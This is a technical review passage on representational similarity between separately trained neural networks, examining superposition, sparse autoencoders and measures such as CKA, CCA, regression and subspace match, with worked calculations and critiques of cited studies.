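If an exact method recovered the features $Z$ from each network, every feature would have a perfect match and the score would be 1. Longon and colleagues give a condition under which exact recovery is possible, the restricted isometry property. For every feature list with few nonzero entries, it requires the squared length of the activity to be within a fraction $\delta<\sqrt2-1$ of the squared length of the list. They state it for lists with up to $K$ nonzero entries, but it has to hold for up to $2K$, because the difference between two such lists can have that many. With $K=1$, their version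 would only require each feature's direction to have a length near 1, so two features could have the same direction.

### Toy networks with known features

To see whether training produces different arrangements, Longon and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data with 64 features. Each feature had a 10% chance of being present, with a random strength between 0 and 1. The most important feature counted about nine times as much as the least important. The networks had to reconstruct all 64 features from a ReLU layer of 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The researchers trained two networks of each size from different random starts.

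The weights of such a network show directly which features it represents and which neurons carry them. For each pair of networks, Longon and colleagues took the features that both represented well and compared how each neuron's weights were distributed over them. Almost no neuron had a counterpart in the other network with a correlation above 0.5, so the two networks had arranged their shared features differently.

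They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 64 latents on each network and compared the pairs by soft matching, first with neurons and then with latents. The results depended on the size of the network:

- With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all 64 features. The score rose sharply when latents replaced neurons, and came close to 1.
- With 16 neurons, the score also rose a great deal.
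- With 8 neurons, the score fell.

Longon and colleagues suspect that the two 8-neuron networks had few features in common, and another of their measurements supports this. At every size, including 8 neurons, the true features correlated better with the autoencoders' latents than with the neurons, so the autoencoders had recovered the features to some extent. The compressed-sensing bound is also consistent with their suspicion. An average input contains 6.4 features, and $6.4\ln(64/6.4)$ is about 15. If the bound's constant is taken as 1, 8 neurons are too few to hold all the features, 16 are just enough and 32 are ample. An 8-neuron network therefore has to leave features out, and two runs may leave out different ones.

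If so, the lower score may be more accurate. Neurons that each mix many features can correlate moderately even when the networks share only some of those features, whereas a feature found in only one network has no true counterpart in the other.

Regression gave mixed results. Recovering one network's features is enough to predict the other's neurons, because regression can mix the features in whatever proportions the neurons require. As expected, latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than neurons did. But predicting latents from latents gave lower scores than predicting neurons from neurons, except with 32 neurons. Longon and colleagues think this is because the errors of two imperfect autoencoders add up.

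These experiments show that identical training can produce different arrangements of the same features, at least in very small networks. They are not an exact test of the formula for the matching score, because each neuron applies a ReLU to its mixture of features, so its output is not a weighted sum of them.

### The effect on spans

A measure that ignores rotation might seem to avoid the problem, because it doesn't matter to such a measure which neurons carry a feature. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that it doesn't. Linear CKA compares $X$ and $Y$ through $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$. With whitened features this equals $\lVert B^\top A\rVert_F^2$, which can be rewritten in terms of the two Gram matrices

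$$G_A = AA^\top, \qquad G_B = BB^\top.$$

Row $i$ of $A$ is the direction of feature $i$, so entry $(i,j)$ of $G_A$ is the dot product of the directions of features $i$ and $j$. The diagonal shows how strongly the network represents each feature, and the other entries show which features overlap. CKA becomes

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(G_A G_B)}{\lVert G_A\rVert_F\,\lVert G_B\rVert_F},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. This is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, if we treat each as one long list of numbers.

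Rotating a layer replaces $A$ by $AQ$ and leaves $AA^\top$ unchanged, so CKA is still unaffected by rotation. If both networks represented all features with equal strength in perpendicular directions, both Gram matrices would be multiples of the identity and the score would be 1. With fewer neurons than features, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so the score depends on whether the same features overlap in both networks. The overlaps differ between the two pentagons because features that are neighbours in one are far apart in the other.

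Liu and colleagues then calculated the score for two independent random arrangements of $n$ features in $m$ neurons. Dividing the expected numerator by the expected denominator gives

$$\frac{m}{m+n-2+\mu_4/\sigma^4},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the mixing weights and $\mu_4$ is the average of their fourth powers. For normally distributed weights $\mu_4/\sigma^4$ is 3. With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, CKA is then about 0.09, although the two networks represent exactly the same features.

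Linear regression gives nearly the same answer. The weighted sums of the first network's neurons can reach only an $m$-dimensional subspace of the $n$-dimensional space of feature mixtures. Let $P = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$ be the projection onto that subspace. The best prediction of $Y = ZB$ is $ZPB$, so the share of variance explained is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\lVert B-PB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert B\rVert_F^2}.$$

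If $B$ is random and independent of $A$, each column of $B$ is a random direction in $n$ dimensions. On average, a fraction $m/n$ of its squared length lies in any given $m$-dimensional subspace. Regression therefore explains about $m/n$ of the variance, or 10% with 100 neurons and 1,000 features. The average squared correlation in CCA is also $m/n$, so even CCA, the most lenient of the usual measures, gives a low score.

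Liu and colleagues checked their formulas in simulations with 1,000 features, of which between 2 and 64 were present on each input, using 200 random pairs of arrangements for each setting. The formulas closely matched the simulations. When 8 features are present at a time, the compressed-sensing bound with $C=1$ is about 39 neurons. At that width, regression between the two networks explains only about 4% of the variance, even though the features may already be recoverable from each network.

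Liu and colleagues note that independent random arrangements are a worst case, so they also tested arrangements that networks learned. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct 1,024 features, with 32 or 64 present at once. Pairs trained from different seeds again scored lower the more they compressed the features. When Liu and colleagues used one network's reconstructed features to predict the other's activity, the score stayed near 1 until the layer became too narrow to recover the features. Sparse autoencoders trained only on the networks' activity, without access to the true features, did nearly as well at widths where recovery was possible.

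The two networks in each pair had the same features by design. The experiment therefore shows that networks can share features and still have a low regression score, but it can't show that real networks share features.

### Pairs that share less and score higher

Compression can even give a pair of networks that shares only some of its features a higher CKA than a pair that shares all of them. Liu and colleagues found this in some cases when they simulated pairs of networks with 1,000 features each, keeping one network's width fixed and varying the other's.

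A short calculation shows why. If each network has $l$ features, a fraction $u$ of them shared, and the arrangements are independent with normally distributed weights, the expected numerator and denominator give

$$\text{CKA}\approx u\,\sqrt{\frac{m_A}{m_A+l+1}\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_B+l+1}},$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the numbers of neurons. Take $l=1{,}000$ and $m_A=450$, which is close to one of the simulated settings. A second network with 150 neurons and all the same features scores 0.20. A second network with 450 neurons and only 70% of the same features scores 0.22. The wider layer more than makes up for the missing features.

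The reversal is a serious problem for comparisons between networks of different sizes. It matters less for two runs of the same network, where both layers have the same width. If the layers also represent the same number of features in independent arrangements, the square root is the same for every pair of runs, and CKA ranks the pairs by the share of features they have in common. The scores would still be far too low.

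### Telling the explanations apart

The low scores depend on the arrangements being different, but in real networks the arrangements may not be fully independent. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that often occur together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never occur together tended to get opposite ones. These patterns come from the data, which every run shares, so they should push all runs towards similar overlaps. Liu and colleagues also mention, from neuroscience, that some kinds of cells, such as those that respond to faces, recur across individuals and species, so brains may reliably give certain important features their own neurons.

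The calculations above suggest a way to distinguish the possible causes of unmatched neurons, though this is an inference and not a result that either group reports. If each run independently arranges many more features than it has neurons, neither the neurons nor their spans should match across runs. So if the spans match well but the neurons don't, independent superposition can't be the main cause. The networks must then be mixing the same directions differently inside a shared subspace, as in a rotation.

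The table gives the predictions for two layers of 100 neurons each. In the rotation case, one layer is a random rotation of the other. In the superposition case, the layers have independent random arrangements of the same 1,000 features. In the missing-features case, each layer has 100 features with one neuron per feature, and the two layers share half of these features.

| Cause of the mismatch | Neurons (best correlation) | Spans (variance explained by regression) | Features, if recovery is perfect |
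| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | about 0.25 | 100% | all match |
| Superposition | about 0.08 | about 10% | all match |
| Missing features | 1 for half of the neurons, near 0 for the rest | 50% | half match |

Comparing spans separates rotation from the other two causes. It doesn't rule out superposition, because two networks could superpose the same features in the same way and differ only by a rotation. The first row would then apply, and superposition would not explain the mismatch.

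Superposition and missing features are harder to tell apart. Their scores for neurons and spans differ in the table because the last row assumes one neuron per feature and half of the features in common. Suppose instead that each layer mixes its 100 features at random over its neurons, and that the two layers have only 10 features in common. The best correlation between neurons is then about 0.08 and regression explains about 10%, the same as for superposition. Only the recovered features can then reveal the cause, so the diagnosis depends heavily on how well sparse autoencoders recover them. The choice of measure also matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) does not interpret CKA and SVCCA scores for sparse features, because lists with no negative entries and few positive ones have a geometry that biases those scores. It instead checks whether the same inputs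 are close neighbours in both networks. Both Longon's and Liu's groups also report mostly higher scores with latents in trained vision networks, but nobody can check those latents against the true features.

A high score for spans can also be misleading, because real features differ in variance. Suppose 50 strong features account for 80% of the variance in two layers of 100 neurons, and both layers give each strong feature its own direction. Another 950 weak features share the remaining 50 dimensions, and each layer arranges them independently. Regression then explains about 81% of the variance, so the spans appear to match well, although the networks arrange 95% of their features differently. CCA weights every direction equally, so its average squared correlation would be only about 0.53.

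## How similar the spans are under strict tests

Li and colleagues concluded that separately trained networks share small subspaces, but they did not measure how closely the subspaces spanned by any two groups of neurons matched. Wang, Hu and colleagues developed an exact test for this in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018). The scores were close to zero in most layers, far below what other measures give for similar networks.

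### Matching sets of neurons

Take the same layer in networks A and B, and choose a set $S$ of A's neurons and a set $T$ of B's neurons. The two sets form an *ε-approximate match* if weighted sums of $T$ can reproduce every neuron in $S$ with a small error, and weighted sums of $S$ can do the same for every neuron in $T$:

$$\operatorname{dist}(s,\operatorname{span}T)\le\varepsilon\lVert s\rVert\ \text{ for all } s\in S,\qquad \operatorname{dist}(t,\operatorname{span}S)\le\varepsilon\lVert t\rVert\ \text{ for all } t\in T.$$

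Here dist is the distance from a neuron's activation vector to the nearest point of the span. If ε is 0, the two spans must be identical.

The union of two matches is also a match, because adding neurons to a set can only enlarge its span. There is therefore a single largest match, the *maximum match*, which contains all the others. The similarity score of Wang and colleagues is the share of all neurons, counting both networks, that belong to it. They find it by removal:

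1. Start with all the neurons of both layers.
2. Remove every neuron of A that the remaining neurons of B can't reproduce within ε.
3. Remove every neuron of B that the remaining neurons of A can't reproduce within ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a full round removes nothing.

The maximum match doesn't show how small the shared groups are, so Wang and colleagues also define a *simple match*, which is a match that isn't a union of smaller ones. Their decomposition theorem shows that every match is a union of simple matches, though there may be more than one way to split it. The networks share individual neurons if the simple matches are mostly pairs, but agree only at the level of large groups if the simple matches are all large.

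In the earlier two-neuron example, B's neurons $y_1$ and $y_2$ are 45-degree mixtures of A's neurons $x_1$ and $x_2$. Suppose B also has a third neuron, $y_3$, unrelated to the other four, and ε is 0.3. The first round keeps both of A's neurons, because $y_1$ and $y_2$ can reproduce them exactly. It also keeps $y_1$ and $y_2$ but removes $y_3$. The next round removes nothing, so the maximum match has four of the five neurons, for a score of 0.8. It is also a simple match. No single neuron of A matches a single neuron of B, because the best pairs leave half the variance unexplained.

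If B lacks $y_2$, its neurons can explain only half of the variance of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the algorithm removes both. $y_1$ then has nothing to match, and the score falls from 0.8 to 0. Linear regression (in either direction), CCA and linear CKA all give this pair of layers a score of 0.5.

### Low scores in most layers

Wang and colleagues trained VGG networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a VGG16 on ImageNet. They trained each design from five seeds, measured activity after the ReLU, and compared every pair. The similarity scores hardly varied from pair to pair. They were very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the input scored higher, as did layers near the output in some of the networks.

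Neither exception is strong evidence that the networks learned the same things. Wang and colleagues point out that each filter near the input has few weights, so the activity there has few dimensions. The first layer of a VGG network is an extreme case. Its filters cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so every preactivation is a weighted sum of the same 27 numbers plus a constant. The layer's 64 neurons will almost always span all the available dimensions, so two such layers will almost always match perfectly before the ReLU, even if their weights are random.

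Two accurate networks must agree near the output because they give the same answers. In VGG16 trained on ImageNet, the layers near the output didn't match, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the network's relatively low accuracy. But agreement on ten categories requires only about ten shared directions. For most of the neurons to match, their activity must also lie mostly within those directions.

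This would also explain another of their results. Even in the layers near the output, where the overall score could be high, there were very few small simple matches. If a layer's activity fills ten dimensions and each neuron mixes them at random, then ten neurons of one network span the same subspace as ten of the other, but no smaller groups do. The layers near the input had few small simple matches either. (At ε above 0 there can be exponentially many simple matches, so Wang and colleagues sampled them instead of listing them all.)

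They offered two readings of their results and did not choose between them. Networks trained from different seeds may learn completely different representations, in which case researchers would have to rethink what it means to interpret a network. Or subspace match may be a poor measure of similarity.

### How strict the test is

A relative distance of ε leaves a share ε² of a neuron's squared length unexplained, so at ε = 0.3 the other network's neurons must account for 91% of it. Wang and colleagues did not subtract the neuron's mean, so the squared length includes it and the required share of the variance is not exactly 91%. For a ReLU neuron whose preactivation is normally distributed with mean zero, the required share is about 87% if weighted sums of the other layer's neurons can produce a constant.

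That is far more than the quarter of the variance that Kapoor and colleagues' linear maps explained in deeper layers. With that fit, a typical neuron would count as matched only if ε were about 0.7 or higher. Scores near zero at small values of ε are therefore to be expected, and they don't show that the layers are unrelated.

The ReLU makes the test even harder to pass. When two wide layers differ only by a random rotation before the ReLU, regression explains 54% of the variance after it, which corresponds to a relative distance of about 0.56. The score is 0 for any ε below that distance, even though the spans before the ReLU are the same.

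Three other properties push the score down:

- One removal can cause others, as the example with $y_2$ showed.
- A neuron that is barely active counts as much as one that dominates the layer.
- The test compares spans of sets of neurons. If two layers share a subspace but every neuron also has a large component outside it, the shared subspace adds nothing to the score.

Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, argued for the second reading. He described two small networks with identical outputs whose hidden layers supposedly had no match, although their activation vectors spanned isomorphic subspaces. But with the weights and inputs he gives, the second network's hidden neurons have the activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), not (1, 0) twice. The outputs then differ, and three of the four hidden neurons match exactly.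 Isomorphism is also too weak a standard, because any two subspaces with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic. By that standard, a layer of random noise could match as well as a layer from a second training run.

A better argument for the second reading is that the same pair of layers can get almost any score, depending on the measure. Suppose two layers have 100 neurons each, all with mean zero. The layers share ten equally strong directions, which hold 90% of each layer's variance. The other 10% is spread evenly over 90 directions that the layers don't share. Each neuron mixes all 100 directions, and 90% of its variance comes from the shared ones.

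| Measure | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.999 |
| Linear regression (variance explained) | 0.90 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 0.10 |
| Maximum match, ε = 0.32 | 1 |
| Maximum match, ε = 0.30 | 0 |

All of these scores are correct. CCA measures the share of dimensions the layers have in common, and regression measures the share of variance. The maximum match jumps from 0 to 1 because every neuron has the same relative distance, $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.316$. In a real layer the distances differ, so the maximum match would rise more gradually, but it would still depend heavily on ε. That is a good reason to report it for a range of ε values, as Wang and colleagues did.

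### Why CKA gives higher scores

The near-perfect CKA in the table comes from the way it weights directions. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the principal directions of the two layers, which are the perpendicular unit vectors that a singular value decomposition gives, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be the variances along them. Kornblith and colleagues showed that

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

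Removing the weights from the same sum and dividing by the number of neurons gives the mean squared correlation of CCA. In CKA, a shared direction with a tenth of the variance in both layers gets a hundredth of the weight. Deleting all 90 weak directions from one layer in the hypothetical pair above would leave its CKA with the original layer above 0.999.

Kornblith and colleagues considered this weighting an advantage and had evidence that the strong directions identify a layer. They trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one at the same depth. Balogh and Jelasity later used the same test on stitching.

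| Measure | Layers identified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation) | 15.1% |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 10.6% |
| CCA (mean correlation) | 1.4% |

This is strong evidence that separate runs develop corresponding layers, and it counts against the idea that they learn completely different representations. But a layer passes this test if it resembles its counterpart more than it resembles the other layers, even if the layer and its counterpart share only a small part of their activity.

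The poor results for CCA don't show that the spans differ, either. If each position in a convolutional layer counts as a separate neuron, the layer can have more neurons than there are images, which guarantees a perfect CCA score. A wide layer can therefore score higher than the layer that actually corresponds. In transformers whose layers all had the same width, every measure matched layers better than chance.

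Kornblith and colleagues also found that the strongest directions in one network were strong in another trained from a different seed, but that the shared subspace had far fewer dimensions than the layer. In the last layer before the output, which has 64 neurons, the shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of categories in CIFAR-10. In this layer, the two networks therefore look much like the hypothetical pair, with a few shared directions and many that differ.

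### When a few images decide the score

The same weighting can also make CKA far too low. Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated, equally strong neurons, and its activity is recorded on 10,000 images. Multiplying the response to one image by 100, while leaving the other 9,999 responses unchanged, lowers the CKA between the original and altered layer from 1 to about 0.1, because that image now accounts for most of the weight.

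Something like this happens in real networks. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) examined large networks in which CKA shows a "block structure", a long run of layers that all look very similar. In those layers, a single principal direction explained a large part of the variance, and removing it nearly eliminated the block. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traced the direction to a small number of images that share a feature, such as background colour, and produce unusually strong activity. The block disappeared without these images.

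These images can differ between training runs, and the dominant direction was highly dissimilar across seeds. A low CKA between two large networks may therefore be due to a handful of images. A researcher can check for this by recomputing CKA without the dominant direction or without the images that produce it.

It is also unclear what a CKA score implies about how networks behave. Athanasiadis and colleagues remark that its values have no intuitive meaning. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared networks trained from different seeds and tested whether their similarity scores tracked their performance on corrupted images. On 16 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog, the rank correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.16 for CKA and from −0.23 to 0.17 for the Procrustes distance, so neither measure helped much in predicting which pairs of networks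 would behave alike. Perhaps the networks were too similar for the differences in score to mean much, but the result is a reason not to read much into small differences between high scores.

### How much similarity chance produces

Even unrelated layers get positive scores when there are too few inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance level of CKA grows with the ratio of neurons to inputs. For two layers of $d$ neurons whose activity on $n$ inputs is all independent and normally distributed, a direct calculation gives a chance CKA of about $d/(n+d)$. Regression scored on the same inputs used to fit it explains about $d/(n-1)$ of the variance by chance, up to a maximum of 1.

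The table gives the values of these formulas for two unrelated layers of 512 neurons. The last row is the average share of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one layer that are also among its ten nearest in the other.

| Measure | 512 inputs | 1,024 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression, or CCA (mean squared) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Linear CKA | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
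| Maximum match, ε = 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Wang and colleagues' strict test thus fails like regression when there are as many neurons as inputs, but it becomes reliable much sooner as inputs are added. In real layers, the CKA expected by chance is usually lower than the table shows, because a few directions dominate their activity.

Formulas like these depend on the distribution of the activity, so Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level from the data:

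1. Compute the score for the two layers.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one layer, so that its response to one image is paired with the other layer's response to a different image, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times, and take the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, where $s$ is the original score, or 0 if $s$ is below the threshold.

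A perfect score remains 1, and anything chance could easily produce becomes 0. If a study reports only the highest score among many pairs of layers, it must also take the highest score from each shuffle, because the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. For CKA, the results closely match those from the formula in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), but shuffling works for any measure. The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. In a convolutional layer, neighbouring positions of one image are not independent, so a researcher who treats positions as separate inputs should shuffle whole images.

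Gröger and colleagues used this method to re-examine a claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of such models on 1,024 images with captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its linear CKA with the vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared nearest neighbours, it hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. They conclude that models grow more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in overall geometry.

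After calibration, all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance, but the increase in similarity with capability mostly disappeared. The models had different designs and used different kinds of data, so we can infer little from these results about how much two seeds of one network share. For seeds, the chance level matters most when researchers compare layers or networks of different widths. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between seeds approaches 1 as networks get wider, and part of that rise could be an effect of width alone.

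### Which claims of shared spans survive

The claim that two training runs span the same subspace holds, at best, in the first layers of convolutional networks. A match there means little because small filters leave the networks few dimensions in which to differ. The claim is false in deeper layers. Wang and colleagues' test may be too strict, but SVCCA and Kapoor and colleagues' linear maps also show that these layers differ considerably.

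There is good evidence for the weaker claim that two runs share some of their strongest directions. These shared directions are far fewer than the neurons, but they are enough to identify corresponding layers almost perfectly. Just before the output, they probably represent little more than the categories the networks learned to recognise. The evidence from the middle layers is more interesting, because the labels force less agreement there, but it is also less precise.

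The most useful estimate comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who estimate that the runs share about a quarter of a typical neuron's variance in the deeper layers and more in the earlier ones. They scored their maps on held-out images, so chance can't have inflated the figure. The shared fraction of the whole layer's variance could be larger if the most active neurons are also the easiest to predict.

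Similarity can exceed chance without exceeding the level found with untrained networks, though. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks are much more similar to each other than to untrained ones. A fairer baseline would compare two untrained networks with each other, since both process the same images with the same design. Wang and colleagues found that such pairs match to some extent, and Kapoor and colleagues' results also suggested that training contributes little to similarity in the earliest layers.

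It is less clear how much the unshared directions matter. Raghu and colleagues discarded most of a layer's directions with almost no loss of accuracy, so a small set of shared directions might cover most of what a network needs for its answers. The unshared directions could be noise, features that only one run learned, or features that both runs learned but arranged differently in superposition.

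## Whether superposition accounts for the unmatched neurons

If two runs learn the same features and differ only in how they arrange them across neurons, extracting the features from each run should reveal matches that comparing neurons misses. Longon, Klindt and Khosla showed this in toy networks, then tested it on full-sized image classifiers in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*.

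### Replacing neurons with latents

Longon and colleagues trained two ResNet50s on ImageNet from different seeds, and two copies of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. In each network they picked an intermediate layer and a deep one, and trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's activity. For each image, the autoencoders keep the few largest latents and set the rest to zero. The researchers then used soft matching to compare each pair of networks on 50,000 images, first neuron with neuron and then latent with latent. They left out latents that never became active (at most about 3%).

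In the ResNet, latents matched better than neurons in the deep layer but worse in the intermediate layer. In the transformer, latents matched better in both layers, and the gain was larger in the deeper one.

Longon and colleagues attribute the difference to depth. They suggest that deeper layers respond to more complex and therefore rarer features, which favour superposition. The intermediate ResNet layer may already keep its features fairly separate, so the autoencoders' errors outweigh any benefit from separating them further. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and didn't measure how rare the features were in either layer. Without that measurement, one could attribute any rise to superposition and any fall to the autoencoders' errors.

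Only the two ResNet layers bear directly on unmatched neurons, and they gave opposite results. The ResNet recordings are of activity just before a ReLU, so each coordinate is the preactivation of a real neuron. The transformer recordings are of the class token's output from the MLP, the part of each block that contains the neurons. In the standard design this output is a weighted sum of neuron activations, so, as in the residual stream, two runs could differ by a rotation and have few matching coordinates without any superposition.

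Even the rise in the deep ResNet layer has two possible explanations. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions along which activity is rare and strong, and it can find them whether they overlap, as in superposition, or are perpendicular but rotated away from the neurons' axes. Latents would match better than neurons in both cases.

An autoencoder has more latents than the layer has neurons, so each latent has more candidates to match, and sparse activity can also change correlations. To control for these effects, Longon and colleagues built autoencoders of the same size and sparsity with random, untrained weights, and matched one network's random latents with the other network's trained latents. Shi and colleagues describe work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) that shows why such controls are useful. Autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored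 close to fully trained ones on several common tests. But a random autoencoder would miss both rotated and superposed features, so Longon and colleagues' control can't distinguish rotation from superposition.

### Why latents predicted each other poorly

Regression is a better test because a rotation doesn't affect it, so if two networks' layers differed only by a rotation, one network's latents couldn't predict the other's neurons better than the first network's neurons could. Longon and colleagues found that the latents generally did predict them better.

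However, in all the trained networks, they got lower scores when predicting latents from latents than when predicting neurons from neurons. They attribute this partly to accumulated errors, as in the toy networks, and suggest that each long list of latents may also contain redundant or spurious entries that the other network cannot predict. They think the same errors also lower the soft-matching scores, but that superposed neurons match so poorly one-to-one that even imperfect latents score higher.

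A calculation shows that superposition can explain the unmatched neurons, but that it isn't the only possible explanation. The calculation compares two cases, each with two runs of 100 neurons, and assumes that all features are uncorrelated and equally strong. In the first case, both runs have the same 200 features in independent random arrangements. The autoencoders recover each feature with a correlation of 0.8, and their errors are independent. In the second case, there is no superposition. Each run has 100 features, which a random rotation mixes across its neurons, and the runs share only half of their features. The autoencoders recover every feature perfectly. The table gives average correlations.

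| Comparison between the two runs | Superposition, imperfect recovery | Rotation, half the features shared, perfect recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best match of a single neuron | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Latents matched one-to-one | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Neurons predicted from neurons | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Latents predicted from latents | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Neurons predicted from latents | 0.80 | 0.71 |

In both cases, latents match much better than neurons but predict each other less well than neurons do. In the second case, every neuron mixes shared and unshared features about equally, so regression explains half its variance, which is a correlation of 0.71. Half of the latents have a perfect counterpart and the other half have none, so their average correlation is 0.50. Errors play no part in this difference.

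Only the last row distinguishes the cases, so the argument for superposition depends on latents predicting neurons better than neurons do. But latents might also predict better because they are nonlinear functions of the neurons. Suppose one run has a neuron whose value is $x$, equally likely to be positive or negative, and the other has a neuron whose value is $|x|$. The two are uncorrelated. But an autoencoder could split the first into $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, which add up to $|x|$, so these latents would predict the second neuron perfectly. Whether this counts as superposition depends on whether the positive and negative halves of one quantity are two features.

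Longon and colleagues also used random autoencoders as a control here. But a trained autoencoder should predict better than a random one even without superposition, because it has learned to preserve the layer's activity, while a random one that keeps only a few latents discards much of it. A fairer comparison would use the original neurons together with ReLUs of random mixtures of them, which adds nonlinear functions without discarding any of the layer's activity.

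Latents also predicted brain activity better than neurons did. For one person viewing photographs in a scanner, the improvement was 13.9% with ResNet50 and 3.5% with the transformer, and results were similar for three other people. Longon and colleagues take this as a sign that latents are closer to what the brain represents, but the improvement would also be expected if latents are just a richer set of predictors. The researchers acknowledge that they can't check how the trained networks arrange their features, and that the autoencoders may construct new representations rather than undo superposition.

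### DINO and CLIP

Liu and colleagues reported a similar comparison in 2026, using two existing vision transformers. DINO learned from images without labels, and CLIP learned from images with captions. Because the models were trained differently, they may well have learned different features.

For each pair of layers $a$ and $b$, Liu and colleagues trained two autoencoders together, each with twice as many latents as its layer has coordinates and with 64 latents active at a time. If $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the two layers' activity on the same image, $E$ the encoders and $D$ the decoders, the training minimised the average of

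$$\sum_{i,j\in\{a,b\}}\bigl\lVert y_i-D_i\operatorname{TopK}(E_j\,y_j)\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where TopK keeps the 64 largest latents. They then compared two regressions on 10,000 images that they had held back from training. One predicted $b$'s activity from $a$'s activity, and the other predicted it from $a$'s latents. In most cases the latents did better.

This is weak evidence for superposition because of the joint training. The term in the sum with $i=b$ and $j=a$ trains $a$'s latents to reproduce $b$'s activity through a linear decoder, and the second regression tests almost exactly that. The comparison is between a linear prediction and a nonlinear one trained for the purpose, and the nonlinear one can do better whenever the relation between the layers isn't linear. Having twice as many latents also helps it. Testing on held-out images guards against fitting noise but doesn't remove this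 advantage. Liu and colleagues don't describe a random-autoencoder control.

They did include a positive control, in which the regressions predicted the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activity. These are in superposition by construction, and latents again did better. This shows that the method detects superposition when it is present, but it doesn't rule out a false positive when two layers differ for some other reason.

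Many of the comparisons may be between two layers of the same model rather than between DINO and CLIP. Liu and colleagues report 630 pairs of layers, which is the number of possible pairs among 36 layers. They recorded at two points per block in CLIP and one in DINO, which gives 36 layers if both models have 12 blocks. In that case, only 288 of the 630 pairs would compare DINO with CLIP. As in Longon's transformers, no nonlinear function acts on single coordinates at any of the recording points.

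Liu and colleagues claim only that the results are consistent with superposition in real networks. Shi and colleagues add that a higher score for latents doesn't establish that the latents are the network's features.

There is also some evidence that two runs may arrange their features alike. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment on adversarial examples by Stevinson and colleagues (2026), which found that the inputs can determine the arrangement. An attack designed for one network works on another to the extent that the same features overlap in both. The success rate of attacks transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the inputs left less freedom in how to arrange the features. Features of real images and text are strongly correlated, so two runs might superpose their features in much the same way. Superposition would then explain why the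 neurons are polysemantic but not why they don't match.

### Other reasons for a neuron to lack a partner

Each of the rival explanations has some support in the existing data. The simplest is that two runs use different numbers of neurons for the same subspace. This can explain only part of the mismatch, because many neurons lack a close partner even when several neurons can be matched to the same one.

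Features can also share a neuron by accident, even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. Lecomte et al. found that both regularization, a penalty that keeps activity or weights small, and noise in the neurons can cause this. Which features share a neuron depends on the random starting weights, so each training run would combine different ones.

But sharing of this kind doesn't reduce correlations much. A neuron that responds equally to two features still correlates at 0.71 with a neuron devoted to one of them. Suppose there are as many features as neurons, all equally strong and independent, and each run assigns every feature to a neuron at random. About 22% of the neurons in use would have no match above 0.5 in the other run. With twice as many neurons as features, the share would drop to about 5%. In AlexNet's conv4, 92% of neurons had no match above 0.5.

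Gurnee and colleagues have data on GPT-2 that also count against chance sharing. They measured the distribution of each neuron's preactivation. Universal neurons, those with a close counterpart in the other runs, were usually well below zero and occasionally very high, as one would expect if each responds to a single rare feature. They also tended to have large weights, which suggests that they matter to the network, because training penalised large weights. The other neurons usually had a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, the same as a normal distribution. (Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from rare extreme values.)

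A neuron that responds to one on-or-off feature, present on 1% of inputs, has a kurtosis of about 98. Mixing three such features equally lowers the kurtosis to about 35, and it takes about 190 to lower it to 3.5. So the typical unmatched neuron in GPT-2 must mix a great many features or respond to something common and graded, rather than combine two or three rare features. Both superposition and a rotation would produce such neurons.

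The same data make it unlikely that most unmatched neurons in GPT-2 each respond only to one rare feature that the other runs missed, because such neurons would also have high kurtosis. The runs may still have learned different features and mixed them across many neurons.

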